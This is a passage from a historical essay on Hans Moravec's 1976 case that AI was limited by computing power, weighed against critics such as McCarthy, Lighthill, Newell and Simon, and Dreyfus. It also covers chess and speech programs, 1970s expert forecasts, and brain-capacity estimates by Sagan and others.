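Moravec began his 1976 essay with animals, arguing that since evolution had arrived at intelligence by several routes, engineers could expect to do the same "in short order". Vertebrates and molluscs share an ancestor that resembled a hydra, a tiny water animal with a net of nerves and no brain. Most molluscs are unimpressive shellfish, but octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl and retreats to its lair several times, then wraps three tentacles round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulls. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with humans was a reptile of 300 million years ago, can tell how many objects they see without counting for groups of up to seven, while people can do so for only three or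 four. Birds also do their more advanced learning with parts of the brain that mammals lack.

Human intelligence alone is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce, because anyone who asks the question must belong to an intelligent species, however rare such species are. That objection does not apply to octopuses and crows, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. But they are evidence about seeing, learning and solving practical problems, not about mathematics or language, and Moravec conceded that no other species had developed a culture like that of modern humans. This limitation weakens his case only slightly, because programs were worst at seeing and solving practical problems.

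The octopus is a bigger problem for his estimate of the gap. It has about half a billion neurons, an eightieth of the forty billion he assumed for a human. By his formula, a machine would need only about 12,500 times the power of a KA-10 to match an octopus, and at the long-run rate that much power would be affordable nine or ten years sooner than enough to match a human. If octopuses are good examples of intelligence, computers were less short of power than he said.

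In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy disputed several of Moravec's claims about biology, and two of his points bear on the argument from evolution. Engineers can build things that evolution cannot reach, so the fact that all clever animals use neurons does not show that neurons are the best basis for intelligence. He also suspected that most of evolution's two billion years had gone into the lower levels, perhaps into single cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. This helps Moravec if anything, because it makes the later step from simple brains to clever ones comparatively quick. But evolution acted on a whole planet of animals at once, so even a quick step may have taken an enormous amount of trial and error.

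Moravec's other analogy was with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people found it "heartbreakingly difficult" without a light and powerful engine. With enough power, he wrote, a shingle will fly. Engineers could then study lift and turbulence with aeroplanes that flew badly.

Moravec chose Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of too little power, but it fits his argument poorly. Langley's unmanned steam models flew in 1896. His full-size aircraft of 1903 had a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower, and it fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wright brothers flew with about 12. The Wrights had learned to control an aircraft without an engine, by flying gliders. Moravec's other example, human-powered flight, supports him better, because flying on very little power was possible but came after flying with engines. In August 1977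 a pedal-driven aircraft, the Gossamer Condor, flew the figure-of-eight course required for a long-standing prize. Its designers had light materials and seventy years of aerodynamics to draw on, much of it developed for aircraft with engines.

The analogy also holds only if more power can make a bad design work. Nearly any flat surface produces lift if it moves fast enough, but programs in general don't work this way. A vision program that looks for the wrong things gets the same wrong answer on a faster computer. Moravec's argument required methods that were already right and merely slow, so McCarthy's denial that most AI problems had "known brute force solutions" was a serious objection.

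### Why so few researchers complained

Moravec thought that slow computers did more than delay results. They made researchers spend their time looking for methods that needed little computation, even where nobody had any evidence that such methods existed. With more power, they could let compilers produce efficient code instead of writing it by hand, and improve existing systems such as the algebra program at MIT, which would in turn help with theory. He expected the first results to be "inefficient kludges" that contributed to their own improvement. (In 1998 Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, went further and argued that AI had tended to improve at the pace at which its researchers got faster machines.)

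Moravec argued that early researchers had noticed the shortage of computer power but had hoped that clever mathematics and better electronics would soon make up the difference. When this didn't happen, he said, they stopped talking about it, partly from wishful thinking, partly because they could do nothing about it, and partly because they feared that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. He also accused some of the most influential people in the field of "scientific snobbery" for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover and only trivial engineering to do afterwards.

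The fear about funding was reasonable, and telling a body like Britain's Science Research Council that the computers were a million times too weak would have taken some courage. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for a PDP-10 like the ones most American laboratories used, and the council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluid flow and had no background in AI, for an independent opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his very critical survey and several replies. According to its online edition, the survey caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade.

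AI's poor results do not prove that speed was useless. Moravec wrote that computers had become ten times better every five years since the early days of AI and that the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". This is awkward for his account of the field's silence, because if a ten-thousandfold improvement over twenty years brought so little, another millionfold might disappoint as well. But the makers' figures for the PDP-10 line show that AI laboratories had received little of that improvement.

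### "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins"

McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. But he added that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

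These statements are consistent, because a small computer may be able to run a program that nobody could have discovered without a large one. McCarthy's concession therefore gives Moravec most of what he needed to argue for buying faster machines, but it does not support a forecast of when machines will think. If the missing ideas might not arrive even with a billion times the power, the year in which a million times becomes affordable is weak evidence for that date.

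The claim that existing computers were good enough is hard to test, because failures could not refute it and only the finished program could prove it. Memory provides a rough check. Turing allowed 10^9 bits for the imitation game, which was about a hundred times the main memory of a KA-10 but would have fit on one of the larger disk drives of the mid-1970s. McCarthy could therefore have been right if Turing's figure was enough, but not if the program needed the 2.8 × 10^20 bits that von Neumann estimated for a lifetime's memory. Hardly anyone now thinks a person remembers that much.

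McCarthy never changed his mind. Moravec remembered him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Basic Questions* (McCarthy, 2007), part of an introduction to AI for general readers, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those computers, from about 1977, were almost exactly the ones he and Moravec had argued about. He also wrote that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive, since most researchers believed that AI needed fundamental new ideas.

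In the same text he gave a general rule that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He applied this to chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". This is a fair complaint from a scientist whose aim is to understand intelligence. It also means that no success on a fast machine could count against him, because he would take the amount of computing as further proof that ideas were missing. Moravec wanted machines that worked and was happy to understand them afterwards, so the two men would have disagreed about what counted as solving the problem even if they had agreed about computers.

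### What a million times more speed does for a search

Lighthill had a different reason for doubting that faster machines would help. Many AI programs of the time solved problems by search, trying a step, then each possible next step, and so on. The possibilities form a tree, and with B choices at each step, there are B^D possible sequences of D steps.

In a game with three possible moves at every turn, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to play the first four moves. A computer with just enough time to examine 81 positions can therefore look four moves ahead. A computer a million times faster can examine 81 million positions in the same time, but it can look only sixteen moves ahead, four times as far, because there are about 43 million ways to play sixteen moves and 129 million ways to play seventeen.

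In general, a computer S times faster can search log S / log B steps deeper. Chess players usually have about 35 legal moves to choose from, which makes the gain much smaller:

| Choices at each step | Extra steps, 20 times the speed | Extra steps, a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 35 (chess) | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 6 (chess with ideal pruning) | 1.7 | 7.7 |

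A step is one move by one player. The last row assumes alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs had used since about 1958. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move clearly bad, it ignores the other replies to that move. At best, this reduces the 35 choices to effectively about six without changing the program's decision, and doubles the depth that any computer can reach. In a search eight steps deep, ideal pruning helps about as much as Moravec's millionfold increase would.

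Lighthill called this growth the combinatorial explosion and thought it was the main general cause of disappointment in AI. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, it quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. The programs that succeeded relied on extensive human knowledge of their subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments and owed its success to a detailed study of how chemical structure affects those measurements. In chess, human experts supplied the rules for judging a position, and the computer contributed only speed and reliability.

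Lighthill also saw that computers were slow, but he drew the opposite conclusion to Moravec's. He admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Yet the program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming, and it was slow even when discussing this tiny world. Moravec would have seen this as a reason to get a bigger computer, whereas Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to make conversation about a much wider world impractical.

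McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. The word "heuristic", which appears all over the AI literature, usually means a device for reducing that explosion. He did not consider programs' dependence on human knowledge a failure, because how to represent knowledge in a computer was one of the field's main problems. On this he and Lighthill were closer than the review's tone suggests, since both thought that search without knowledge would fail on any computer.

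The table applies only to problems where the program has to search blindly or nearly so. Moravec's simple operators on pictures do not branch, so their running time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, and a computer a million times faster can process a million times as many pixels in the same time. The combinatorial explosion is therefore a strong objection to relying on speed for proofs and plans, but a weak one for early vision, on which Moravec had based his estimate.

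### Fifty thousand chess patterns

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie-Mellon University, wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and accepted the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, in October 1975. In their published lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), they defined a problem as a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. A system shows intelligence by generating good candidates early, so how much it searches does not measure its intelligence.

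They used school algebra as an example. Someone could solve 7X + 3 = 2X + 18 by trying one number after another. A better method compares the equation with the form of the answer, "X = something", and removes the differences. Subtracting 2X from both sides leaves 5X + 3 = 18, subtracting 3 leaves 5X = 15, and dividing by 5 gives X = 3. The search tree has only one branch at each step, and larger numbers don't add any steps.

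Their other example was a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover it exactly. A computer could try all the arrangements, but the colours of the squares prove that none works. Every domino covers one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same argument works for a board of a thousand squares by a thousand, where an exhaustive search would be infeasible at any speed Moravec could have imagined. Newell and Simon admitted they did not know how a program would find such an argument, and suspected that it would have to search through ways of describing the problem rather than through arrangements of dominoes.

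Newell and Simon reported that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while programs sometimes examined a million or more. They attributed the difference to knowledge. A master recognises something like 50,000 patterns on the board and remembers what to do about them. Newell and Simon warned against using "brute force" to make up for ignorance. Theory did not rule out good chess by brute-force search, but they thought experience had made it much less promising.

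A rough calculation suggests that a KA-10 could have run a player of this kind. At about 200 bits each, 50,000 patterns would take 10 million bits, slightly more than the machine's full memory. If rejecting an unsuitable pattern took ten instructions, checking all of them against one position would take half a second at 1 MIPS. Checking a hundred positions would take just under a minute, or a little over two minutes at the makers' figure for its average speed, which is within the three minutes or so that tournament players have for each move. The field lacked the patterns and a way of getting them into the computer.

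Newell and Simon made an exception for programs that had to see, hear or move about. None had come near human performance, and they attributed part of the human advantage to the specialised parallel hardware of the eye and ear. Moravec, whose essay appeared two months after their lecture was printed, agreed. They also mentioned a shortage of people and resources, which he and McCarthy left out. They thought this shortage and the work needed to build each new system had been the main limits on progress so far.

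### Brains that may not be digital

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, doubted that a digital computer was the right kind of machine. His *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) was the decade's best-known philosophical attack on AI. A reviewer of the book explained in The New York Review of Books that a digital machine represents all its information with elements that are each in one of two states, and works in a series of separate steps. In a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus called the idea that the brain works this way a hypothesis "which has had its day". He argued that the parts of a brain interact strongly, unlike those of a computer, so biology, if relevant, counted against digital intelligence. He also cited evidence that the brain works like an analogue computer, in which quantities vary continuously. He did not object in principle to an artificial being with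 a body and components sufficiently like human ones.

This criticism seriously weakens Moravec's second estimate, which depended on treating a neuron as a two-position switch, but it weakens the forecast less. With enough arithmetic, a digital computer can imitate a continuous quantity as closely as needed, and because neurons are noisy, the imitation need not be very exact. If each of Moravec's switches takes a thousand operations to imitate, human equivalence comes fifteen years later at the long-run rate.

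Most cells in the retina respond with smoothly varying voltages rather than pulses, so the retina is largely an analogue device. A short digital program can still pick out edges much as the retina does. This does not show that such a program could recognise a face or understand a sentence, and Dreyfus was right that nobody in the 1970s had rules for doing either.

Dreyfus treated whether the mind works like a computer as a separate question from the one about the brain, and as harder to define. The question about the mind matters more for McCarthy, who did not care how neurons worked. He thought that the steps needed to solve a problem depend more on the problem than on the solver, and that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Seymour Papert of MIT was much ruder about an earlier version of Dreyfus's criticism. His paper *The Artificial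 Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (reproduced on the Daily Papert website) complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. The objection is logically fair, but anyone who claims that an algorithm exists still has to produce it.

By the end of the decade, some people blamed the way computers were organised. Roberts (1981), a freelance writer who had attended an AI conference at Stanford, argued in *Byte* magazine that computers could do worse than brains even with logic devices that switched a million times faster than neurons, because a computer runs the whole task through one processor. To recognise a friend, in his example, the computer scans the picture dot by dot, spends perhaps a minute or more on a mathematical transformation, and then compares the result with each stored face in turn. If the friend parts his hair differently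 and tilts his head, the comparison fails. Many processors working together would shorten the processing time, but they would not make the comparison cope with such changes in appearance. Moravec's network of processors would have had the same limitation, unless its speed helped someone find a better way of comparing faces.

### Chess on a faster computer

Chess offered the closest thing to an experiment on speed. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5*, an appendix on the Northwestern University program, that the same version played in the national computer championship of 1975 and in two tournaments in 1976. Only the computer changed, to a more powerful Control Data Cyber 170. In one of the 1976 events, the Paul Masson tournament in California, the program beat an all-human field in the B division, for players well below master strength, according to Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine*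 (1977). It also won the Minnesota Open, running on the Cyber 176 with its twentyfold gain in speed. Moravec dates that win to 1977, but the magazine puts both wins in 1976.

Making a chess program twenty times faster lets it look less than two moves further ahead, even with ideal pruning. Lighthill was right that speed adds little depth, but he had not considered how much a little more depth might improve play. In 1972 he described the best programs as equal to experienced county club players. Five years later, one of them had won a tournament against players in the grades just below master.

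The comparison isn't clean, because nobody entered the program in the same human tournaments on the old computer, and because its method had also changed. Earlier versions had tried to pick out plausible moves and ignore the rest, as human players do, but from 1973 the program examined every legal move to a certain depth. McCarthy had noticed in his review of Lighthill's survey that chess programs usually went wrong because they had not examined a line of play, and much less often because they had misjudged a position. Examining every move prevents such omissions within the depth of the search, and a faster computer can search deeper. His diagnosis fits this brute-force approach rather well, though he concluded that master-level play would need "chess ideas", such as how to use an advanced pawn and a rook together.

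In 1968, McCarthy and several other researchers predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, according to ChessBase's *Computer chess history*. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet them a total of £1,250 that no computer would win a match against him in that time. Computers became faster and programs improved over the decade, but none had beaten Levy in a match when the bet ran out in 1978. McCarthy's share of the loss, by his own account, was £250.

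Moravec saw chess as good evidence that speed could achieve what many experts expected only from knowledge. Newell and Simon had called brute force unpromising less than two years before the Minnesota win. But chess has exact rules, and its programmers already had a method that improved with every increase in speed, while vision researchers had no such method to run on a Cyber 176.

### A thousand words of speech

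The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid for much American AI research, ran a project on understanding speech from 1971 to 1976. Its planners asked for a system that could follow connected speech with a vocabulary of a thousand words and make errors in fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. They allowed the system to take a few times as long as the utterance itself on a 100-MIPS computer, or about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A KA-10 running at the average speed its makers gave would take 13 minutes to execute that many. The planners thus accepted from the start that useful speech understanding needed far more power than an AI laboratory had, although 100 MIPS was only a hundred times Moravec's figure for the KA-10.

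A Carnegie-Mellon program called Harpy met the targets in 1976 with about a tenth of the computation, some 28 million instructions per second of speech. It combined the vocabulary, the pronunciations and the permitted sentences into one large network of sounds. As it listened, it followed only the most promising paths through the network. Hearsay-II, another program from the same university, was more elaborate. Separate parts of it worked on sounds, words, grammar and meaning and posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard", an arrangement that Newell and Simon had praised in an earlier version. Hearsay-II needed about three times as much computation as Harpy and made more mistakes.

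Harpy's result partly supports McCarthy, since a good choice of method provided a tenfold gain that the planners had expected to get from hardware. Lighthill had written in 1972 that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and four years later researchers had a working system without waiting for a much faster computer. However, Harpy could not handle ordinary conversation, because it accepted only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar for a single task, such as finding documents.

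Even so, a KA-10 would have needed over a minute to process each second of speech. That was fast enough for researchers to test whether Harpy's method worked, but using it in conversation would have required a computer about seventy times as fast.

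## What researchers and the public were told to expect

Four years before Moravec wrote his essay, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI estimated how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). He offered them only as a sample of opinion, because he thought an objective basis for such forecasts was "lacking at present".

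### The poll of 1972

Muehlhauser gives the answers about human-level intelligence as percentages:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarks that the respondents do not seem especially optimistic, although early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. Grace takes the median answer to be 50 years, or 2022. That is right if the respondents chose from a short list of waiting times, but if the middle group's answers were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

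Moravec's original forecast of ten years from 1976 would have put him in roughly the most optimistic quarter of this group. His later forecast of 2010 for truly smart machines was close to the middle.

The poll is weak evidence of what the field believed. *Michie Survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, notes that Michie explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser adds that nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so "fifty years" could have been a firm expectation or a rough guess. He knows of no other expert survey on the question before 2005.

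In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish forecasts based on expert judgement from those that extend a trend without explaining its causes. They find models generally more reliable than judgement. This supports Moravec's method for forecasting the price of computers, but his assumption that software would keep pace was a judgement, like the answers in the poll.

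### Going to the tobacconist

Michie himself assessed progress by listing what an intelligent system should be able to do. It should build an internal picture of its surroundings, use that picture to plan, look for the information it needs along the way and recover when a plan fails. It should also cope with untidy surroundings, accept new goals and learn from its successes and failures.

By this standard, the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon was not intelligent. A few equations described everything it had to deal with, and its programmers had prepared routines for all the probable situations. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door might be locked, and other people would be about.

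Some experimental program already had each ability on the list, but no program had them all. Michie thought that complete systems of the most primitive kind were "not very far off". He left open how long it would take to get from such systems to near-human performance. Of these abilities, researchers least understood generalising from examples, which he considered central to intelligence.

He also offered an explanation for why seeing and moving were so difficult for machines. Everyone is a grandmaster at these tasks, he wrote, after practising them for most of their waking life, so they seem easy. Moravec attributed the same difficulty to the special wiring of the human nervous system. The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different forecasts. If practice is the reason, the date depends on how soon programs can learn, which a price curve for transistors does little to predict.

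The poll also included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents nevertheless expected machine intelligence to enhance human culture.

In June 1972 Michie and nine other men from AI research and related industries had met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss such dangers. One worry was that city dwellers would come to depend for electricity, policing and banking on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control. The group suggested auditing programs and writing programs that could make sense of other programs.

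*Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a 2023 history of the meeting, criticizes the participants for putting off action to an uncertain future. It presents their claim that 1972 was "too early" to speculate as disingenuous and motivated partly by fear for their funding. Moravec accused the field of keeping quiet about its slow computers for a similar reason. The history makes his accusation more believable but does not confirm it, because it concerns what researchers admitted about social risks rather than hardware.

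### Cheap chips and useful products

The other forecasting study of 1973, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, dealt mainly with products. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), who worked at Lockheed's research laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute, used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

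Their paper also has a table of opinions about human-level intelligence, from which Muehlhauser took his percentages. The numbers appear to come from Michie's poll. A later collection of AI forecasts listed the two publications as separate surveys, which Grace believes was an accident. The median of fifty years therefore comes from one group, not from two groups that agreed.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a blog post by the law firm Aird & Berlis, summarizes the predicted products, which included speech recognition, translation, medical diagnosis, robot tutors and household robots. The researchers also identified applications that might be dangerous, such as automatic identification of people and computer psychiatry.

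According to the same post, they predicted that by 1998 a single-chip computer would run 20 million instructions per second and have 65K of internal memory. The price is garbled in the post but seems to be about one dollar. That is close to Moravec's trend. He priced a machine of roughly KA-10 power at $1,000 in 1976. At his steady rate, one such machine would cost about 4 cents in 1998, and twenty would cost 80 cents.

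So at least some AI researchers expected the same fall in prices three years before Moravec's essay. They did not need an estimate of the brain's computing power, since a cheap chip would matter for translation or diagnosis even if it came nowhere near human equivalence. The four researchers also wrote "Intelligent machines are on the way" (1974) for a wider audience of engineers in IEEE Spectrum.

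### Three to eight years, or five to 500

Magazine readers could have formed a very different impression of AI from the one the poll gave. In 1970 *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Other researchers supposedly thought fifteen years more likely.

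Minsky denied having made the prediction, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach's *Life* article. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, complained that many quotations were imaginary or out of context and that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The article is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky thought, though it does show what *Life* told its readers.

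Some early predictions were genuine. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Like the *Life* quotation, this was a judgement about how quickly research would progress.

By the time Moravec was writing, McCarthy was giving reporters a much vaguer answer. In 1977 he told one reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". In 1978 he gave the same range for household robots.

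McCarthy's range of five to 500 years includes Moravec's forecast of ten, but it is wide enough to include almost any other. At the long-run rate, computing becomes ten times cheaper in five years and 10^100 times cheaper in 500, so McCarthy clearly did not think the price of computers would determine the date. A reporter visiting the Stanford laboratory in 1977 could have heard either forecast, depending on whether he spoke to McCarthy, the director, or to Moravec, one of McCarthy's students.

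### Sagan's ten trillion bits

The astronomer Carl Sagan brought brain arithmetic to a far larger audience with *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which won a Pulitzer Prize. He assumed ten billion neurons with about a thousand synapses each and supposed that each synapse holds the answer to one yes-or-no question. The brain then holds

10^10 × 10^3 = 10^13 bits,

or ten trillion. With ten thousand synapses per neuron, it would hold ten times as much. McCulloch had arrived at the same figure by another route.

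Sagan's estimate is of storage, which in Moravec's terms is compute energy rather than compute power. Sagan attached no date to it. He believed that computers of the time processed information far faster than brains did, and he attributed the brain's abilities to clever packaging and wiring.

Matching Sagan's figure of 10^13 bits would take about a million fully equipped KA-10s, each with 9.4 million bits of main memory. This ratio does not confirm Moravec's millionfold gap a third time, because it compares memory rather than processing power and the agreement is a coincidence.

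Two machines that each store 10^13 bits are equal by Sagan's count, even if one is a thousand times as fast as the other. If the slower machine fetches one 36-bit word every microsecond, as the KA-10 did, it needs a little over three days to read everything once, while the faster one needs less than five minutes. A scene that the faster machine could analyse in a second would take the slower one about a quarter of an hour.

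The brain's speed also depends on how often each synapse is active. If each passes on one signal a second, the brain handles 10^13 signals a second, and if each passes on a hundred, it handles 10^15. If a signal counts as one computer instruction, which is a further guess, the brain equals between ten million and a billion KA-10s. That is 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's figure, and at the long-run rate it would move his date 5 to 15 years later.

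Sagan's figure could have produced a forecast of its own, for storage. At the price Moravec gave for memory in 1976, a tenth of a cent per bit, 10^13 bits would have cost $10 billion. At the steady rate, the price would come down to a million dollars in twenty years, or 1996. A buyer would then have room for as much information as Sagan thought a brain could hold, but no idea what to put in it. (Cheaper, slower storage such as disks would bring the date forward.)

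One bit per synapse is a convenient assumption with little support. A synapse can vary in strength, so it could hold more than one bit, but Sagan himself accepted that some synapses must duplicate the information in others.

He also pointed out that 10^13 two-way switches have 2^(10^13) possible combinations, far more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. This is true, but it is much less impressive than it sounds, because a very small memory also has more combinations than there are particles. If there are about 10^80 particles, 266 switches are enough, and eight words of KA-10 memory contain 288 bits. Nearly all of the combinations may also be useless.

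### Jastrow's generations and Evans's switches

Robert Jastrow, a physicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, predicted in a February 1978 essay for *Time* that the sixth generation of computers, in the 1990s, would begin to match the human brain in compactness and reasoning power. He described four generations to date, from vacuum tubes to the latest chips, and expected a fifth in the 1980s. He returned to intelligent machines in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), a book about the evolution of the brain.

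Jastrow's date is later than Moravec's first forecast and easier to remember, but it is hard to check. Computer generations are defined by their components and don't correspond to a fixed gain in speed, so readers can't calculate whether the sixth generation or the ninth should match the brain. With Moravec's forecast, they can replace forty billion neurons with eighty-six billion and see how far the date moves.

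Christopher Evans, a psychologist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, compared computers with the brain by physical size in *The Mighty Micro* (1979), which also became a television series. He asked readers to imagine a machine with as many switching elements as a brain and described how it would shrink as tubes gave way to transistors and then to chips. His forecasts extended to 2000, and he adopted Good's idea of the ultraintelligent machine.

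Von Neumann's figures show why the picture is so effective. At 10 to 100 cubic centimetres each, ten billion components from the 1950s would fill between 100,000 and a million cubic metres. Packed a million times more densely, the same number would fit into a cubic metre or less. But counting parts leaves out how fast they work and, as Shannon had objected, how to connect them.

Sagan, Jastrow and Evans probably did much more than Moravec to make the public think that computers might catch up with the brain. Their figures show no sign that they got the idea from him. Sagan's book and Jastrow's essay both came out before Moravec's argument reached a magazine, and each man measured something different from what Moravec measured. Neuron counts had circulated since the 1940s, and anyone who had bought a pocket calculator knew that electronics were getting cheaper.

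### Moravec's readers

McCarthy, the first known reader of Moravec's 1976 draft, was not persuaded. His comments show that the draft got serious attention at Stanford, but not that it changed the laboratory's plans.

The less technical version appeared in 1979 in *Analog*, a science-fiction magazine that also ran articles about science. Moravec included the millionfold gap, but he also described elephants that stuffed mud into the bells round their necks so that they could steal bananas at night, and speculated about the intelligence of giant squid. He concluded that intelligent machines were the last step in a revolution that might replace DNA-based evolution altogether. The article was entertaining but unlikely to help a funding agency decide which computers to buy.

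In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec adapted the argument to space travel. He thought human-equivalent machines would have an overwhelming advantage in space because people need heavy life-support machinery and robots do not. He also simplified the vision estimate, but made an arithmetic error. He gave the visual cortex 10,000 simple operations a second, "or 3 million an hour", and a computer program 30 an hour, which makes the program 100,000 times slower. But 10,000 a second is 36 million an hour, so the program would be 1.2 million times slower.

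The wrong answer matches the figure of 100,000 in his earlier essay, which explicitly allowed for operations that a computer could skip. The new version drops that allowance, but the arithmetic error lowers the result to the same figure. A reader who checked the calculation would have found a gap twelve times wider than the stated one, with no explanation for the difference.

By the early 1980s the argument had appeared in a laboratory draft, a science-fiction magazine and an essay on space. McCarthy's reply remains the clearest evidence of what a colleague thought of it. Moravec recalled that he had given up hope of an Apollo-sized programme by the late 1970s, which suggests that he had not persuaded funders.

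The known reasons for the changes in AI funding were different. Muehlhauser mentions Lighthill's survey in Britain and, in the United States, a law that pushed military research money towards practical projects. Funding returned in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task. One called R1 helped Digital Equipment Corporation, the maker of the KA-10, configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the American and British governments and companies responded with programmes of their own.

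Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of those years was mostly about selling expert systems, and that human-level machines were a minor theme. Among the forecasts he examined, he found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for something like human-level AI. Two were by Moravec, and the third was by the AI researcher David Waltz in 1988. All three projected the growth of computer power forward to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

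Three forecasts by two people are too few to establish that forecasting from hardware was the standard method of the period, and Muehlhauser warns that the collection is probably biased towards forecasts that were easy to find. Waltz's use of the same method is not enough to show that he got it from Moravec. Most AI researchers in those years seem to have avoided giving dates because they had seen what happened to earlier forecasts.

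Cheaper computers did help the expert-systems boom. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, told *Fortune* that the new systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical as computer power got cheaper. Moravec had predicted that sort of benefit from faster machines. But Minsky and Schank meant their remark as a criticism, and they thought any really significant advance would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

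## How the estimates and the dates held up

By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected anyone to build a supercomputer for artificial intelligence, and he decided to make his case again, more carefully, in a book. Harvard University Press asked McCarthy, who had argued with Moravec about raw computing power ten years earlier, for his opinion of the manuscript. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), McCarthy recommended publishing it and found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He also complained that some of the ideas for tiny future computers were wishful thinking.

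### From the retina to the brain

The new estimate started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of a picture. The retina reports on a million points about ten times a second, so matching it takes

100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 operations per second.

Moravec then multiplied this by the size of the brain relative to the retina. In *Mind Children* (1988) he used a factor of 10,000, which gave 10^13. In his 1998 article he used 100,000, which gave 10^14, or 100 million MIPS. He explained in 2004 that he had first scaled by the number of neurons and later by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

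Neither factor agrees with modern measurements. A retina has about 100 million neurons and a brain has 86 billion, or 860 times as many. Scaling by neurons therefore gives a little under 10^12, roughly Moravec's original estimate from the 1970s. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about eleven square centimetres and is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. The brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres are therefore only about 5,000 times the retina's volume, and scaling by volume lowers the estimate to 5 × 10^12.

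In one of several comments published with Moravec's article, Anders Sandberg noted that the neuron counts implied a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that the estimate was too low, but a smaller factor would make it too high. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and material, so he expected it to maximize the computation in each cubic centimetre, which is a reasonable guess. He admitted that the retina, which has to be thin and transparent, might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

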